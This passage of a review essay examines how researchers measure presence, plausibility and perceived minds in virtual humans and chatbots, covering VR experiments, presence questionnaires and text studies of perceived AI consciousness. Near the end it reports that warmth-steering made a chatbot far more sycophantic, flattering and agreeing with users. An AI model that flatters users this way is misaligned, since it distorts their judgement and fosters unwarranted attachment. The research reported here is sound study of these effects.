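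Skarbez suggests that motivation hid the effect on the other measures. Thirty of the 32 students said they would use the system if it were available, and people who want to practise may tolerate its faults. The man preparing for his interview has the same motivation, so he might rate an avatar highly and complete the session even if its replies stopped fitting the conversation several times.

### Two experiments at a virtual cliff

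Skarbez then ran two experiments to find a measure that could distinguish the place illusion from the plausibility illusion. *Immersion and coherence in a stressful virtual environment* (Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton, 2018) also reports them. In both, participants carried balls around virtual rooms and finally dropped them over the edge of a deep pit. Each experiment had 32 participants in four groups, one for each combination of high or low immersion and high or low coherence. A measure that separates the illusions should give different readings for the group with high immersion and low coherence and the group with low immersion and high coherence. A difference between the group with both high and the group with both low would only show that the measure distinguishes a good system from a bad one.

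The first experiment varied one thing for each illusion. The field of view was either 60 or 30 degrees, and the instructions were either true or false. For example, participants were told that a lift would come once they had dropped ten balls, but in the low-coherence groups a timer controlled it. No measure separated the illusions. Skarbez thinks the differences between conditions were too small, which seems likely because a participant who dropped the tenth ball at about the time the lift was due would have had no reason to suspect a timer.

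The second experiment made the differences larger. The high-immersion groups had the wider view, real objects to touch and suitable sounds. In the low-coherence groups, dropped balls could hang in the air or float upwards, the scoreboard never changed, and the lift teleported. Skarbez recruited only young men who exercised regularly and didn't smoke, because heart rate varies widely between people. The table gives the average number of high answers (6 or 7) on two established presence questionnaires.

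| Immersion | Coherence | Witmer–Singer | Slater–Usoh–Steed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| High | Low | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Low | High | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| High | High | 12.9 | 4.3 |

The test compares the two middle rows, which neither questionnaire distinguishes well. The Witmer–Singer scores mainly show that presence was higher when everything worked. On the other questionnaire, the worst system scored almost as well as the best. Skarbez takes this as a sign that people prefer consistent quality, even when it is poor. The result could also be noise, because each group had only about eight people.

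Parts of the Witmer–Singer questionnaire did better. Scores on its naturalness questions varied with coherence (87% probability) and hardly at all with immersion (54%). Scores on its sound and touch questions varied with immersion, but this means little because the high-immersion groups had been given more to hear and touch. The naturalness questions are more promising, though they may measure whether people noticed the balls floating rather than whether events seemed to be happening.

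Heart rate also differed by coherence, but not by immersion. It rose when participants in the low-coherence groups first encountered the balls that behaved unrealistically (87% probability). Skin conductance, which increases with sweating, showed no matching rise. Skarbez suggests that heart rate responds to both confusion and stress, while skin conductance responds only to stress. Physical effort is another possible explanation, because chasing balls that didn't fall may have taken more walking and reaching. At the pit, the rise in heart rate did not depend on coherence or immersion.

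### Heart rate, sweat and a fire in a bar

In 2002 Meehan and colleagues proposed using such bodily responses as a proxy for presence. If a person's heart speeds up at a virtual precipice as it would at a real one, something about the precipice must be convincing. Participants don't need to understand the concept of presence, and the response is hard to fake.

Measuring bodily responses only works when researchers know how the body would respond to the real event. Slater and colleagues point out that nobody knows what heart rate to expect from someone in a virtual room with a table and some chairs. Adding a frightening event gives researchers something to measure but may ruin the scenario they wanted to study. Responses also fade with repetition. Skarbez reports that when Meehan took people to the edge of a virtual pit twelve times over four days, their reactions shrank, though never to zero.

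A more serious problem is that the same reading can have opposite meanings. At the precipice, a faster heart rate suggests that the drop seems real. In the second cliff experiment, heart rates were higher when balls floated upwards, which should have made the environment less plausible. A researcher who saw only the heart rates might conclude that the floating balls made the environment more convincing.

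*A Separate Reality* describes a 2007 experiment by Spanlang and colleagues in which a fire broke out in a virtual bar and the virtual people there at first ignored it. Participants' heart rate and skin conductance showed significant arousal, which Slater and colleagues count as evidence that bodily responses can serve as a proxy for presence. They may be right, but it is also very odd for everyone to ignore a fire, and the participants might have been reacting to that.

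If the participants had stayed calm, that would not have shown that their presence was low either. People in a real bar also look around to see whether anyone else is worried, so calm drinkers could make a fire seem harmless without making it seem unreal. The drinkers' indifference could also have made the fire less plausible while the sense of being in the bar remained strong. A single presence score would not distinguish these cases. Adding a condition in which the drinkers run for the door would help. Ríos and Pelechano found that participants in a virtual train station tended to follow virtual travellers who suddenly started running.

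The man at the laptop might have damp palms because the interview seems real, because the avatar's pauses unsettle him, or because he is thinking about next week's real interview. To find out which, he would need at least a comparison with an equally stressful task that has no interviewer.

Ochs and colleagues (2022) tried a measure better suited to conversation. They recorded features of doctors' speech, such as sentence length, while the doctors gave bad news to a virtual patient. They then used machine learning to predict from these features how much presence and copresence the doctors reported afterwards. This measure doesn't require a frightening event, and speech is easy to collect from a voice assistant. But because the model was trained to predict questionnaire answers, it can't be more valid than the questionnaires.

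### Breaks in presence

Slater and Steed suggested in 2000 that researchers could count failures of the place illusion. On this view, the illusion normally holds while the head tracking works, with occasional interruptions. Slater and colleagues define a break in presence as any perceived event that makes participants aware of their real surroundings. For example, a participant might walk into a laboratory wall, get tangled in cables, or notice that a tree is a flat picture.

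Participants can report a break in presence when it happens. Reporting it does little harm because the illusion has already gone, and participants don't need to know the researchers' terms. Slater and Steed used a probability model to estimate presence from the times of these reports, and the estimates correlated with questionnaire scores.

However, people may forget to report a break when they are absorbed, or report one because they think the experimenter expects it. Researchers have tried to detect breaks from bodily responses instead. In one experiment, they interrupted a social scene and could work out from participants' skin conductance when the interruptions had occurred. But bodily signals can miss a break or indicate one that didn't happen. A sudden, planned interruption is also easier to detect than a participant's small doubt.

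When a participant reports only that "it broke", the experimenter can't tell which illusion failed. Walking into a wall mostly disrupts the illusion of place, while a character who repeats himself disrupts plausibility or the sense that somebody is there. Based on the cliff experiments, Skarbez and colleagues suggest that failures of place and plausibility belong to a wider class of "breaks in experience", which all make the experience worse. If participants can't tell these breaks apart, counting them won't measure the illusions separately unless the experimenter controls what goes wrong.

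Some failures happen gradually rather than at one identifiable moment. Slater and colleagues describe a study in which people entered a virtual bar and met life-sized characters who looked at them, gestured and talked. Participants reported very high presence at first, but it declined as they realised that the characters did not answer their questions and kept repeating the same behaviour. The display could have been working perfectly throughout, but a researcher who had only a low presence score from the end of the session might have blamed the equipment instead of the characters' behaviour.

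Chatbots can probably fail in the same gradual way. If the avatar answers three different disappointments with "I'm sorry, that must have been hard", it may seem less like a person to the man each time, without his noticing an interruption. An experimenter would do better to ask him several times during the session how much the avatar seems like a person than to wait for an interruption.

### Doctors under pressure from virtual patients

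*The Responses of Medical General Practitioners to Unreasonable Patient Demand for Antibiotics* (Pan, Slater and colleagues, 2016) measured a professional decision, rather than the feelings or small reactions measured in the experiments described above. Twelve experienced general practitioners and nine trainees put on headsets and saw an elderly patient, Ms Garcia, who had a sore throat and a mild cough. Her symptoms suggested a virus, which antibiotics don't treat, but her daughter demanded antibiotics anyway. If the doctor resisted, the daughter grew angrier, saying that the refusal would ruin her holiday and that she would complain to the health authority. An experimenter chose the characters' lines from a control panel.

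Eight of the nine trainees and seven of the twelve experienced doctors prescribed the antibiotics. The analysis gives a 92% probability that trainees are more likely to prescribe. The article's sentence reporting this figure reverses the groups, as the counts show. Afterwards the doctors answered questions about both illusions, and their typical scores were at or above the middle of the scale. One wrote that the characters seemed to be "putting me under pressure". Others complained of delays and expressionless faces.

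Among the experienced doctors, those who reported stronger illusions were less likely to have prescribed. The statistical model's average estimates, added together, imply that one more point of plausibility on the seven-point scale roughly halves the odds that such a doctor prescribes, though this is very uncertain with twelve people. Among trainees, a stronger place illusion was associated with more prescribing, and greater plausibility with less. Only one trainee refused, so that pattern depends heavily on a single person.

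Pan and colleagues didn't vary how real the consultation seemed, so their results don't establish that doctors take their duty more seriously when a consultation feels real. Such an effect would be important because it would mean that an illusion can change a considered decision by people who know the patient doesn't exist. But refusing to prescribe could instead have made the consultation feel more real. The experimenter ended the scenario as soon as a doctor agreed to prescribe, so doctors who refused stayed longer and heard the daughter's angriest lines. Alternatively, conscientious doctors may both refuse unnecessary antibiotics and engage more fully with a simulation.

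It is also hard to say how much the daughter's anger affected the doctors, because no group met a calm daughter and some doctors might have prescribed anyway. Some gave a delayed prescription, which the yes-or-no question didn't record. The study does show that busy doctors will engage with virtual patients and make the sort of decision they make at work. Researchers could test whether how real the encounter feels changes that decision by keeping the script and its length the same for everyone and varying the delays before the characters answer.

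Even then, it would matter which illusion was responsible. Feeling pressed by an angry woman seems to involve a sense that somebody is there, but the study didn't measure social presence separately. A doctor could also give in out of a habit of ending arguments with a prescription.

### Being looked at

In virtual reality, a character's gaze is probably the cue that comes closest to suggesting a mind. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* summarises several experiments on gaze. Bergström and colleagues found that a virtual string quartet was more plausible when the musicians occasionally looked at the participant. Steed and colleagues found the same when virtual refugees waiting on a beach returned the participant's glances. In a third experiment, participants walking in a virtual crowd preferred people who sometimes looked at them to those who ignored them.

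These researchers treat gaze as a contributor to plausibility. This fits Slater's conditions, since a returned glance is a response to the participant, but it is also a sign that somebody has noticed them. In the model of Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton, gaze could act through plausibility, copresence or both. Experiments that measure only plausibility can't show which of these is happening.

People sometimes feel noticed when nobody could have noticed them. *High-Quality, High-Impact Augmented Virtuality System for the Evaluation of the Influence* describes a virtual sports bar that contained recordings of people. Some participants tried to interact with them or felt observed, and one said it was as if they were "real and existed, not just a recording". Slater and colleagues report that when a virtual character turns away by chance, participants often claim she does so whenever they look at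 her. In a study of paranoia, people without psychosis reported hearing voices in a virtual social scene that contained none.

As with the virtual concert, the researchers can be sure these impressions are mistaken, but it is unclear how many of these people believed what they said. Someone who says it felt as if a recording was watching them has reported an illusion, and may know that the recording wasn't watching them.

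Behaviour doesn't settle whether people credit a virtual character with a mind either. *A Separate Reality* describes an experiment in which Kastanis and Slater gave a learning program control of a virtual character. The program learned to steer people to a chosen spot by moving the character too close to them, which made them back away. Backing away from a stranger is a social response, so the character may have seemed like a person to them, but people would also jump back from a falling metal cube. The obvious control is an object that approaches in the same way. Slater and colleagues used a cylinder, which moved towards participants before a virtual character and then a real person did. If people retreat just as far from a cylinder, their retreat from the character is no evidence that they have credited it with a mind.

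## Questionnaires: can people report the two illusions separately?

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a virtual character seems like somebody, so the obvious alternative is to ask people. The man at the laptop could say whether the interview seemed to be happening and, separately, whether the interviewer seemed to be somebody. But researchers have worded such questions in many ways, and scales with the same name can cover quite different things. Sterna and Zibrek (2021), in *Psychology in Virtual Reality*, count over 40 social presence questionnaires in one literature review, and say that only a minority had been properly validated. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, report that 81 studies of virtual agents used 89 questionnaires between them, about three-quarters of which appeared in only one paper.

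### What the items ask about

The Networked Minds measure is one of the better-tested questionnaires for social presence. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, list its 36 statements in six groups. The copresence statements cover company, such as whether the partner noticed the user. The other groups cover attention and connection, such as whether the two understood each other and whether one person's mood affected the other's.

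Most of the statements come in mirrored pairs, such as "I could tell how (my partner) felt" and "(My partner) could tell how I felt". The second statement is as straightforward as the first when the partner is human, but when the partner is an AI avatar, it is close to a question about the avatar's mind. The man might agree with it because the avatar said it was sorry at the right moment, or because he thinks the avatar understood what losing a job is like. This ambiguity matters because the *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2* covers artificially intelligent partners as well as human ones.

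Mal, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Human Coherence and Plausibility*, wrote eleven statements for rating the plausibility of a virtual human. They follow Latoschik and Wienrich in treating plausibility as a match with expectations, so the statements ask whether the figure's behaviour suits its appearance and whether the figure suits its surroundings. The statements use the term "virtual character" because the word "human" might lead people to expect more realism. Slater and colleagues' objection to the floating-cube questionnaire applies here too, because someone could agree with all eleven statements about a dummy standing still in a shop window.

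More than 120 researchers helped to develop the ASAQ, which has 90 statements about 19 aspects of dealing with an artificial agent. It has separate statements for coherence, social presence, trust, intentions and emotions. The statements about intentions and emotions come closest to measuring mind attribution, but people are likely to take those about emotions more literally. "Has no clue of what it is doing" can be a figure of speech, since people also say it about printers. "Experiences emotions" is harder to read that way, although a user may still mean the character and not the software, as Clark and Fischer argue about children and robots. Colombatto and colleagues collected ratings of ChatGPT's mental states, which measure mind attribution more directly.

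| Scale | Sample item | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, Pimentel and Vinkers (2021), in *Copresence With Virtual Humans in Mixed Reality* | "I had the feeling that the interaction was really happening" | The event |
| Virtual human plausibility, Mal and colleagues | "The virtual character fit into the virtual environment" | Whether the figure suits the scene |
| Copresence, Harms and Biocca | "(My partner) noticed me" | The company |
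| Emotional understanding, Harms and Biocca | "I could tell how (my partner) felt" | The connection |
| Social presence, Fitrianie and colleagues | "[The agent] is a social entity" | What kind of thing the other is |
| Emotion, Fitrianie and colleagues | "[The agent] experiences emotions" | The other's inner life |

The man could easily agree that the interview was really happening, since he was answering questions, and still deny that the avatar has emotions. But different answers from one person don't show that the scales measure different things across many people.

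### Scales that should not move as one

If two scales are meant to measure different things, their scores should not always rise and fall together. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. Suppose a school gives pupils a reading test and an arithmetic test, and they rank in nearly the same order on both. The two abilities may go together, or the arithmetic test may consist of long word problems and mostly measure reading. Similarly, a plausibility scale and a social presence scale might both mostly measure how impressed people were.

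The correlation between two sets of scores usually understates how closely the underlying feelings are related, because careless or inconsistent answers weaken it. A standard correction is

r_true ≈ r / √(α₁·α₂)

where r is the observed correlation and α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales, which show how consistently people answer the items within each. In the ASAQ data, the reliability is 0.67 for social presence and 0.68 for coherence. If scores on these two scales correlated at 0.55 (an invented number), the corrected correlation would be about 0.81. A researcher who looked only at the 0.55 might think the scales were much more distinct than they are.

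However, the correlation doesn't have to be zero, since one feeling may contribute to the other, as in the model of Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton.

Fitrianie and colleagues tested discriminant validity most thoroughly. They showed 532 people short videos of someone interacting with one of 14 agents, including Siri, a robot dog and a real dog. They then repeated the test with 534 new people and 15 other agents, including a zombie and a fish. The answers fitted a model in which each statement belongs to only one scale. In the second sample the fit index was between 0.93 and 0.97, and values above 0.90 count as good. But a single model containing all the scales did not run properly, so they tested smaller groups of related scales. They flag pairs of scales that correlate at 0.80 or more as a possible concern.

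Social presence was also the hardest aspect to write clear statements for. Experts who matched statements to aspects assigned the social presence statements to something else about a quarter of the time, more often than for any other scale. Another limitation is that these participants watched someone else's conversation. A spectator can judge whether an agent is a social entity without any sense of being with it.

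Harms and Biocca tested their measure on 240 students, who each talked for about five minutes with another student who was secretly working for the researchers. They started with 100 statements and dropped 64 that were confusing or didn't fit, and the remaining 36 formed the six expected groups. Some of this fit was bound to occur because they chose the statements using the same students' answers, so a fresh sample would have been a fairer test. Mal and colleagues analysed 650 ratings by 65 students, who watched videos of ten figures standing about and then waving. Their statements formed two groups, one about the figure itself and one about its match with the surroundings.

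All three tests distinguish between parts of a single questionnaire, and none compares a scale for the plausibility illusion with one for social presence. The ASAQ comes closest because it includes coherence, but coherence is thought to be one cause of plausibility, and an agent can be perfectly coherent in a scene that never seems real.

Students in Harms and Biocca's study talked face to face, by video or by instant messenger, so the scale can also be checked by comparing scores across these conditions. Social presence theory predicts higher scores for video than for text, but copresence was about the same (4.53 for video and 4.50 for text, on a seven-point scale), and students who typed gave higher scores for understanding each other's emotions (4.82 against 4.42). Harms and Biocca accept that either their measure is too insensitive or the theory is wrong. If the theory is wrong, a chatbot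 may not need a face to give people a sense of connection, although these students knew they were typing to a human.

### A broom falls behind a virtual woman

Pimentel and Vinkers measured copresence, connectedness and plausibility with separate scales in one experiment. They used mixed reality, in which a see-through headset makes virtual figures appear in the user's actual room. Sixty-five people from a technology company completed two rounds of stacking virtual cubes with a silent virtual woman, who stood across a table from them in a cluttered storage room. Before the second round, a hidden experimenter made a real broom fall loudly behind her. For about half of the participants she turned to look, and for the others she kept her eyes on the participant.

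| Measure, from 1 to 5 | She ignored the broom | She looked round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence, first round | 3.67 | 3.80 | not reported |
| Copresence, second round | 3.96 | 4.31 | 0.02 |
| Connectedness | 3.19 | 3.32 | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | 3.31 | 3.45 | 0.39 |
| Liking (47 people) | 3.76 | 3.76 | 0.98 |

(Pimentel and Vinkers also give 3.12 for the first plausibility figure, but only 3.31 is consistent with their reported test.)

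Copresence rose in both groups, perhaps because people had got used to the task, but it rose more when the woman looked round (p = 0.008). Connectedness and liking hardly differed between the groups. Pimentel and Vinkers conclude that copresence is distinct from feeling connected to someone. This seems reasonable, since we can notice a stranger on a train looking up at a noise without feeling any closer to him.

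The result for plausibility is less clear. A rise in copresence alone would be surprising if copresence depends on plausibility, as Slater and colleagues think, but the experiment doesn't establish that plausibility stayed the same. The reported standard errors are consistent with a true difference in plausibility of anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5 points, which includes the 0.35-point difference in copresence. The test for copresence was also more sensitive, because participants rated copresence after both rounds but plausibility only after the second.

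The items also have problems. Ten of the fifteen copresence statements are about whether the other person paid attention or responded, including "I think that the other person noticed what I was paying attention to". When the woman turns towards a crash that the participant has just heard, this statement nearly describes what she did. Scores for the five statements about sharing a space would be more informative. One of the sample plausibility items is about whether the other person seemed "part of the real environment", which concerns her rather than the event. Participants had no reason to doubt the event, because a broom really had fallen.

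### A result that depends on a copying error

In *A Virtual Reality Simulation of Drug Users' Everyday Life*, Christofi, Michael-Grigoriou and Kyrlitsias (2020) came closer to asking about events and people separately. Forty participants experienced nine scenes from the life of Mark, an office worker who becomes addicted to cocaine after his mother's death. Half wore a headset, a motion-capture suit and gloves, so that Mark's body moved as theirs did. The others used a desktop computer and could only turn the view with a mouse. Neither group could interact with the characters.

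Participants answered six questions about the plausibility of the situation, such as how far they had behaved as if it were real. Another five were about the plausibility of the virtual people, such as how often participants had caught themselves treating the characters as real despite knowing better. Christofi and colleagues report that the headset group scored 0.59 higher for the situation on a standardised scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and that the difference for the virtual people was 1.08, which was significant (p < 0.001).

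This would be weak evidence that people can report the two illusions separately, even if every number were right. A p-value slightly above 0.05 for one scale and a tiny one for the other don't show that the two effects differ. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, run from about −0.03 to 1.20 for the situation and from 0.54 to 1.62 for the people, so they overlap a good deal. The right test would take the difference between each participant's two scores and compare that difference across the groups.

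The numbers for the virtual people are probably wrong too. They match the numbers for body ownership (the feeling that Mark's body was the participant's own) to the third decimal place. The accompanying analysis also lists four questions, with labels such as "Mybody" and "Twobodies", although the scale for the virtual people had five. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong results. A separate score for the virtual people seems to have existed, because its correlation with empathy in the desktop group (0.56) differs from that of body ownership (0.48). Christofi and colleagues published their data, so another researcher could work out the correct result. Until then, the study supports no conclusion about whether the headset made the virtual people more plausible.

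Other research gives some reason to doubt a difference as large as 1.08. Oh and colleagues list five comparisons of headsets with desktop screens, and none found an effect on social presence, though social presence is not quite the same as finding virtual people plausible. Within the desktop group of the drug-use study, participants' distress correlated almost equally with the plausibility of the situation (0.514) and of the people (0.513). These correlations give no sign of two separate feelings, but a group of 20 people is too small to rule them out.

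An experiment with 20 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Fitrianie and colleagues calculate that detecting a medium-sized difference between two agents takes up to 116 people per group, depending on the scale. Showing that a cue affects one illusion more than the other usually takes even more people, because the difference between two effects tends to be smaller than the effects themselves. A study of 40 people can show that participants understand the questions and can suggest which effects are worth testing, but it can't establish that the two illusions are separate.

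### How colourful was your day?

A more basic worry is that a questionnaire may create the feeling it is meant to measure. In 2004 Slater made up an attribute, "the colourfulness of your day", and asked 74 people online about the day before. People who reported a more colourful day also tended to have got more done, and to describe the day as good and pleasant. Yet they had almost certainly never thought of their day as more or less colourful until Slater asked. *A Separate Reality* points out that participants who rate their sense of "being there" may likewise never have had that feeling, or at least never noticed it, before they read the question.

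The demonstration doesn't quite show that the answers were meaningless. "Colourful" is an ordinary word for something lively, and people may have used it to report that they had enjoyed themselves. In that case the scale measured enjoyment rather than a new property of days. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from correlations or high reliability, since people can answer consistently about something they had never considered before the questionnaire.

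A researcher might ask chatbot users to rate how conscious the chatbot is from 0 to 100. Someone who uses it only to convert recipes may never have thought about this. She might choose 30 because the chatbot is fluent, then answer questions about its feelings and intentions to fit that rating. If other users do the same, the researcher would find that people who rate the chatbot as more conscious also say it has more feelings, and could easily mistake this for evidence of beliefs they held before being asked.

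This may partly explain why, in Colombatto and colleagues' study, ratings of consciousness predicted stated trust but not the use of advice. Researchers could check by adding a made-up attribute to the questionnaire, such as how "colourful" the chatbot's personality is. If ratings of colourfulness predicted stated trust as strongly as ratings of consciousness did, the correlation between consciousness ratings and trust would be weak evidence of a specific link between the two.

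Nobody worries about how colourful their day was, though, while some users do ask unprompted whether a chatbot is conscious, as Richard Dawkins did. For them, a questionnaire records a view they already hold, even if it can't be used to identify which of Peters's ten attitudes that view is. A survey average mixes these people with the users who were converting recipes, so it would help to ask respondents first whether they had ever thought about the matter.

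The timing of the question matters too. If the man answers only after the interview, he has to rely on memory, but answering during it requires him to step back from the experience. Slater and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much this disturbs people in a headset. Asking him repeatedly whether the avatar seems like a person would reveal a gradual decline, but it might also give him the idea that the avatar could be one. An experimenter could measure this effect by asking half of the participants beforehand and checking whether they then thank the avatar more often than the others.

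Researchers can also let people describe the experience before suggesting any terms. After the virtual rock concert, participants wrote short essays. A program scored how positive each essay was, and the researchers looked for common themes among essays with similar scores. From this they learned that some women had found the audience threatening, which no presence questionnaire would have asked about. Chatbot users could likewise write a few sentences about a conversation before seeing the word "conscious". The direct question is still needed afterwards, because some users will write too little to analyse, and a user who doesn't mention a mind may not have thought it worth mentioning.

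## Text experiments: wording, warmth, memory and framing

When people describe a chatbot in their own words, they hardly ever mention consciousness. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday matters such as food. Afterwards, 75% chose one of the two points nearest "conscious" on a five-point scale. But when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

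These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and even two human coders often disagreed. Someone could also believe a chatbot is conscious without giving this as the reason it seemed human. Still, the gap suggests that many of the 75% hadn't thought about consciousness until they saw the rating scale, much as nobody had thought about how colourful their day was until Slater asked.

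Text experiments are a good way to study such impressions because the experimenter can reword a reply, add a memory or change the product's description without a face or voice complicating the comparison.

### Sentences that make a chatbot seem conscious

For *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each. The table lists the features, with invented examples from the interview avatar.

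| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive self-reflection | "I notice that I keep going back to your first answer." |
| Logical reasoning | "You left before the merger, so it can't have been the reason." |
| Empathy | "That must have been hard for you." |
| Emotionality | "Hearing that makes me sad." |
| Knowledge | "Many firms hold two rounds of interviews." |
| Fluency | "Ah, 'restructuring', that old chestnut." |
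| Unexpectedness | "Your career reminds me of a river delta." |
| Subjective expressiveness | "I think you're wrong to hide the dismissal." |

Kang and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each respondent:

rating = b₀ + b₁·(self-reflection) + b₂·(reasoning) + … + b₈·(subjective expressiveness)

Each b estimates how much that person's rating changes when a feature goes up by one point and the other seven stay the same. If someone's b₁ were 0.4, a passage scoring 4 for self-reflection would get a rating 0.8 points higher than an otherwise identical passage scoring 2.

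The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. Among those 82, self-reflection significantly raised the ratings of 39, expressions of the AI's own emotions raised those of 35, and knowledge lowered those of 39. Empathy made little difference. The avatar's "I'm sorry, that must have been hard" is mostly empathy, so it should make the avatar seem less conscious than "Hearing that makes me sad", even though both are kind replies to bad news.

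Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because the researchers defined emotionality as experiencing and expressing subjective feelings, and self-reflection as reflecting on one's internal states. Respondents had also just read an explanation of subjective consciousness, so they may have rated how much each passage talked about inner experience, whether or not they believed what it said.

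In *AI and Consciousness*, a review arguing that researchers have neglected the causes of perceived AI consciousness, Comșa (2026) calls the result for knowledge surprising because some psychologists treat competence as a main ingredient of seeming human. Comșa suggests that the chatbot may have seemed less human because its intelligence was so great or so alien. A simpler explanation is that people expect software to know facts, so they don't take knowledge as a sign of anything more. Either way, a chatbot that recites facts could seem less conscious and also give users more reason to follow its advice. This would fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it intelligent, but not if they thought it conscious.

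Respondents also differed from each other. Kang and colleagues multiplied each person's coefficients by a measure of their statistical reliability, then grouped people with similar profiles. They found seven clusters:

- People in four clusters responded mainly to one feature that raised their ratings: unexpectedness, self-reflection, subjective expressiveness or emotionality.
- People in one cluster gave lower ratings to fluent passages.
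- People in another gave lower ratings to knowledgeable passages and higher ratings to fluent ones.
- People in the last gave lower ratings to knowledgeable passages and were fairly indifferent to everything else.

The exact number of clusters means little because each had only about twelve people and there was no second sample to check them against. The more useful finding is that fluency can affect different people in opposite ways, which an average effect near zero could hide.

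The people who responded to unexpectedness could help distinguish the two illusions. An unexpected reply is less coherent, so it should weaken the plausibility illusion. If the same reply makes the chatbot seem more like somebody, it weakens one illusion while strengthening the other. Kang and colleagues didn't measure plausibility, and a surprising metaphor may still be coherent coming from a witty interviewer, but unexpectedness would be a good cue to test.

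All 99 passages came from the same model, so it is hard to argue that a respondent who rated one passage 5 and another 1 was right about the model both times. Even if the model's inner state differed between passages, respondents could judge it only from the wording.

The respondents read these passages but did not converse with the model, and nothing in the text was addressed to them or depended on what they had said. The ratings can therefore show which sentences people associate with consciousness, but not what makes someone feel that they are with another mind.

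### Warmth in five doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to a chatbot themselves, and varied how warm it was using a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before producing its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's output in a chosen direction. If h is the model's own list at that layer and v is the steering vector, the model carries on with

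h′ = h + λ·v

where λ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one distant version. Adding v makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the higher doses, the chatbot tended to joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and act as if it was invested in the user.

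Instructing the chatbot to be friendly would have been simpler, but a user can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, the warmth of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for a strongly steered model.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person kept the same dose throughout. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half British politics. Half of the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

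The table compares people who had the two friendly doses with people who had the two distant ones, after repeated exposure. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 |
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
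| AI assistants are conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Perceived understanding combines questions about feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. These questions resemble the Networked Minds statements, so this is probably the trial's closest measure of social presence. Warmth clearly raised it, but people found the warm chatbot no more helpful than the cold one.

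They did rely on the AI slightly more, which could be an early sign of over-trust because they didn't find it more helpful. But the reliance score combines acting on the AI's advice with wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, so warmth could have raised only the wish to talk. The difference is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

Attachment and engagement peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and fell at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at robots that look almost human. They also found that the vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter the user. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% between doses of −1.5 and 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. The flattery, rather than the warmth itself, may have put off some participants at a dose of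 1.

Perceived understanding also fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendly chatbots, much as presence gradually declined in the virtual bar with the repetitive characters. But sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week. People can apparently become more attached to a chatbot while feeling less understood by it.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, although it took extra time. Nass and Moon might explain this as a habit, like the thank-you at the end of the interview. A habit should be about as strong after one conversation as after twenty, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-session trial. Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups could be responsible. Politeness also calls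 for a goodbye more after a month of conversations than after one, so a habit that depends on how long people have been talking could produce the same pattern.

### What seems conscious and what is believed to be

At the end of the month, participants answered a question about how conscious AI assistants "seem to you when you interact with them". They also answered five questions about whether AI assistants really are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, feel hurt by insults and feel pleased by thanks. Kirk and colleagues averaged the answers to these five.

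The first question comes closer to measuring the social presence illusion, while the others measure belief. The friendly chatbots raised the first score by 11.0 points and the second by 4.9. The first score correlated only weakly with each belief question (0.28 to 0.30), while the belief questions correlated much more strongly with one another. Warmth therefore seems to affect people's impression that a chatbot is conscious more than their belief that it is.

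A point may not mean the same in the 11.0 and 4.9 figures, because one score comes from a single question and the other from five. Most participants also thought AI was not really conscious, and some who answered near zero may have become less certain without changing their answer much. But even the smaller change is a change in belief, and it followed conversations with one chatbot whose friendliness the researchers had set in advance.

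The same-model criterion doesn't apply directly here, because steering changes what happens inside the model. But the questions were about AI assistants in general, and participants were randomly assigned to the version they talked to. That assignment couldn't change what other AI assistants are, yet the two groups came to disagree about them, so at least one group's average answer must be wrong.

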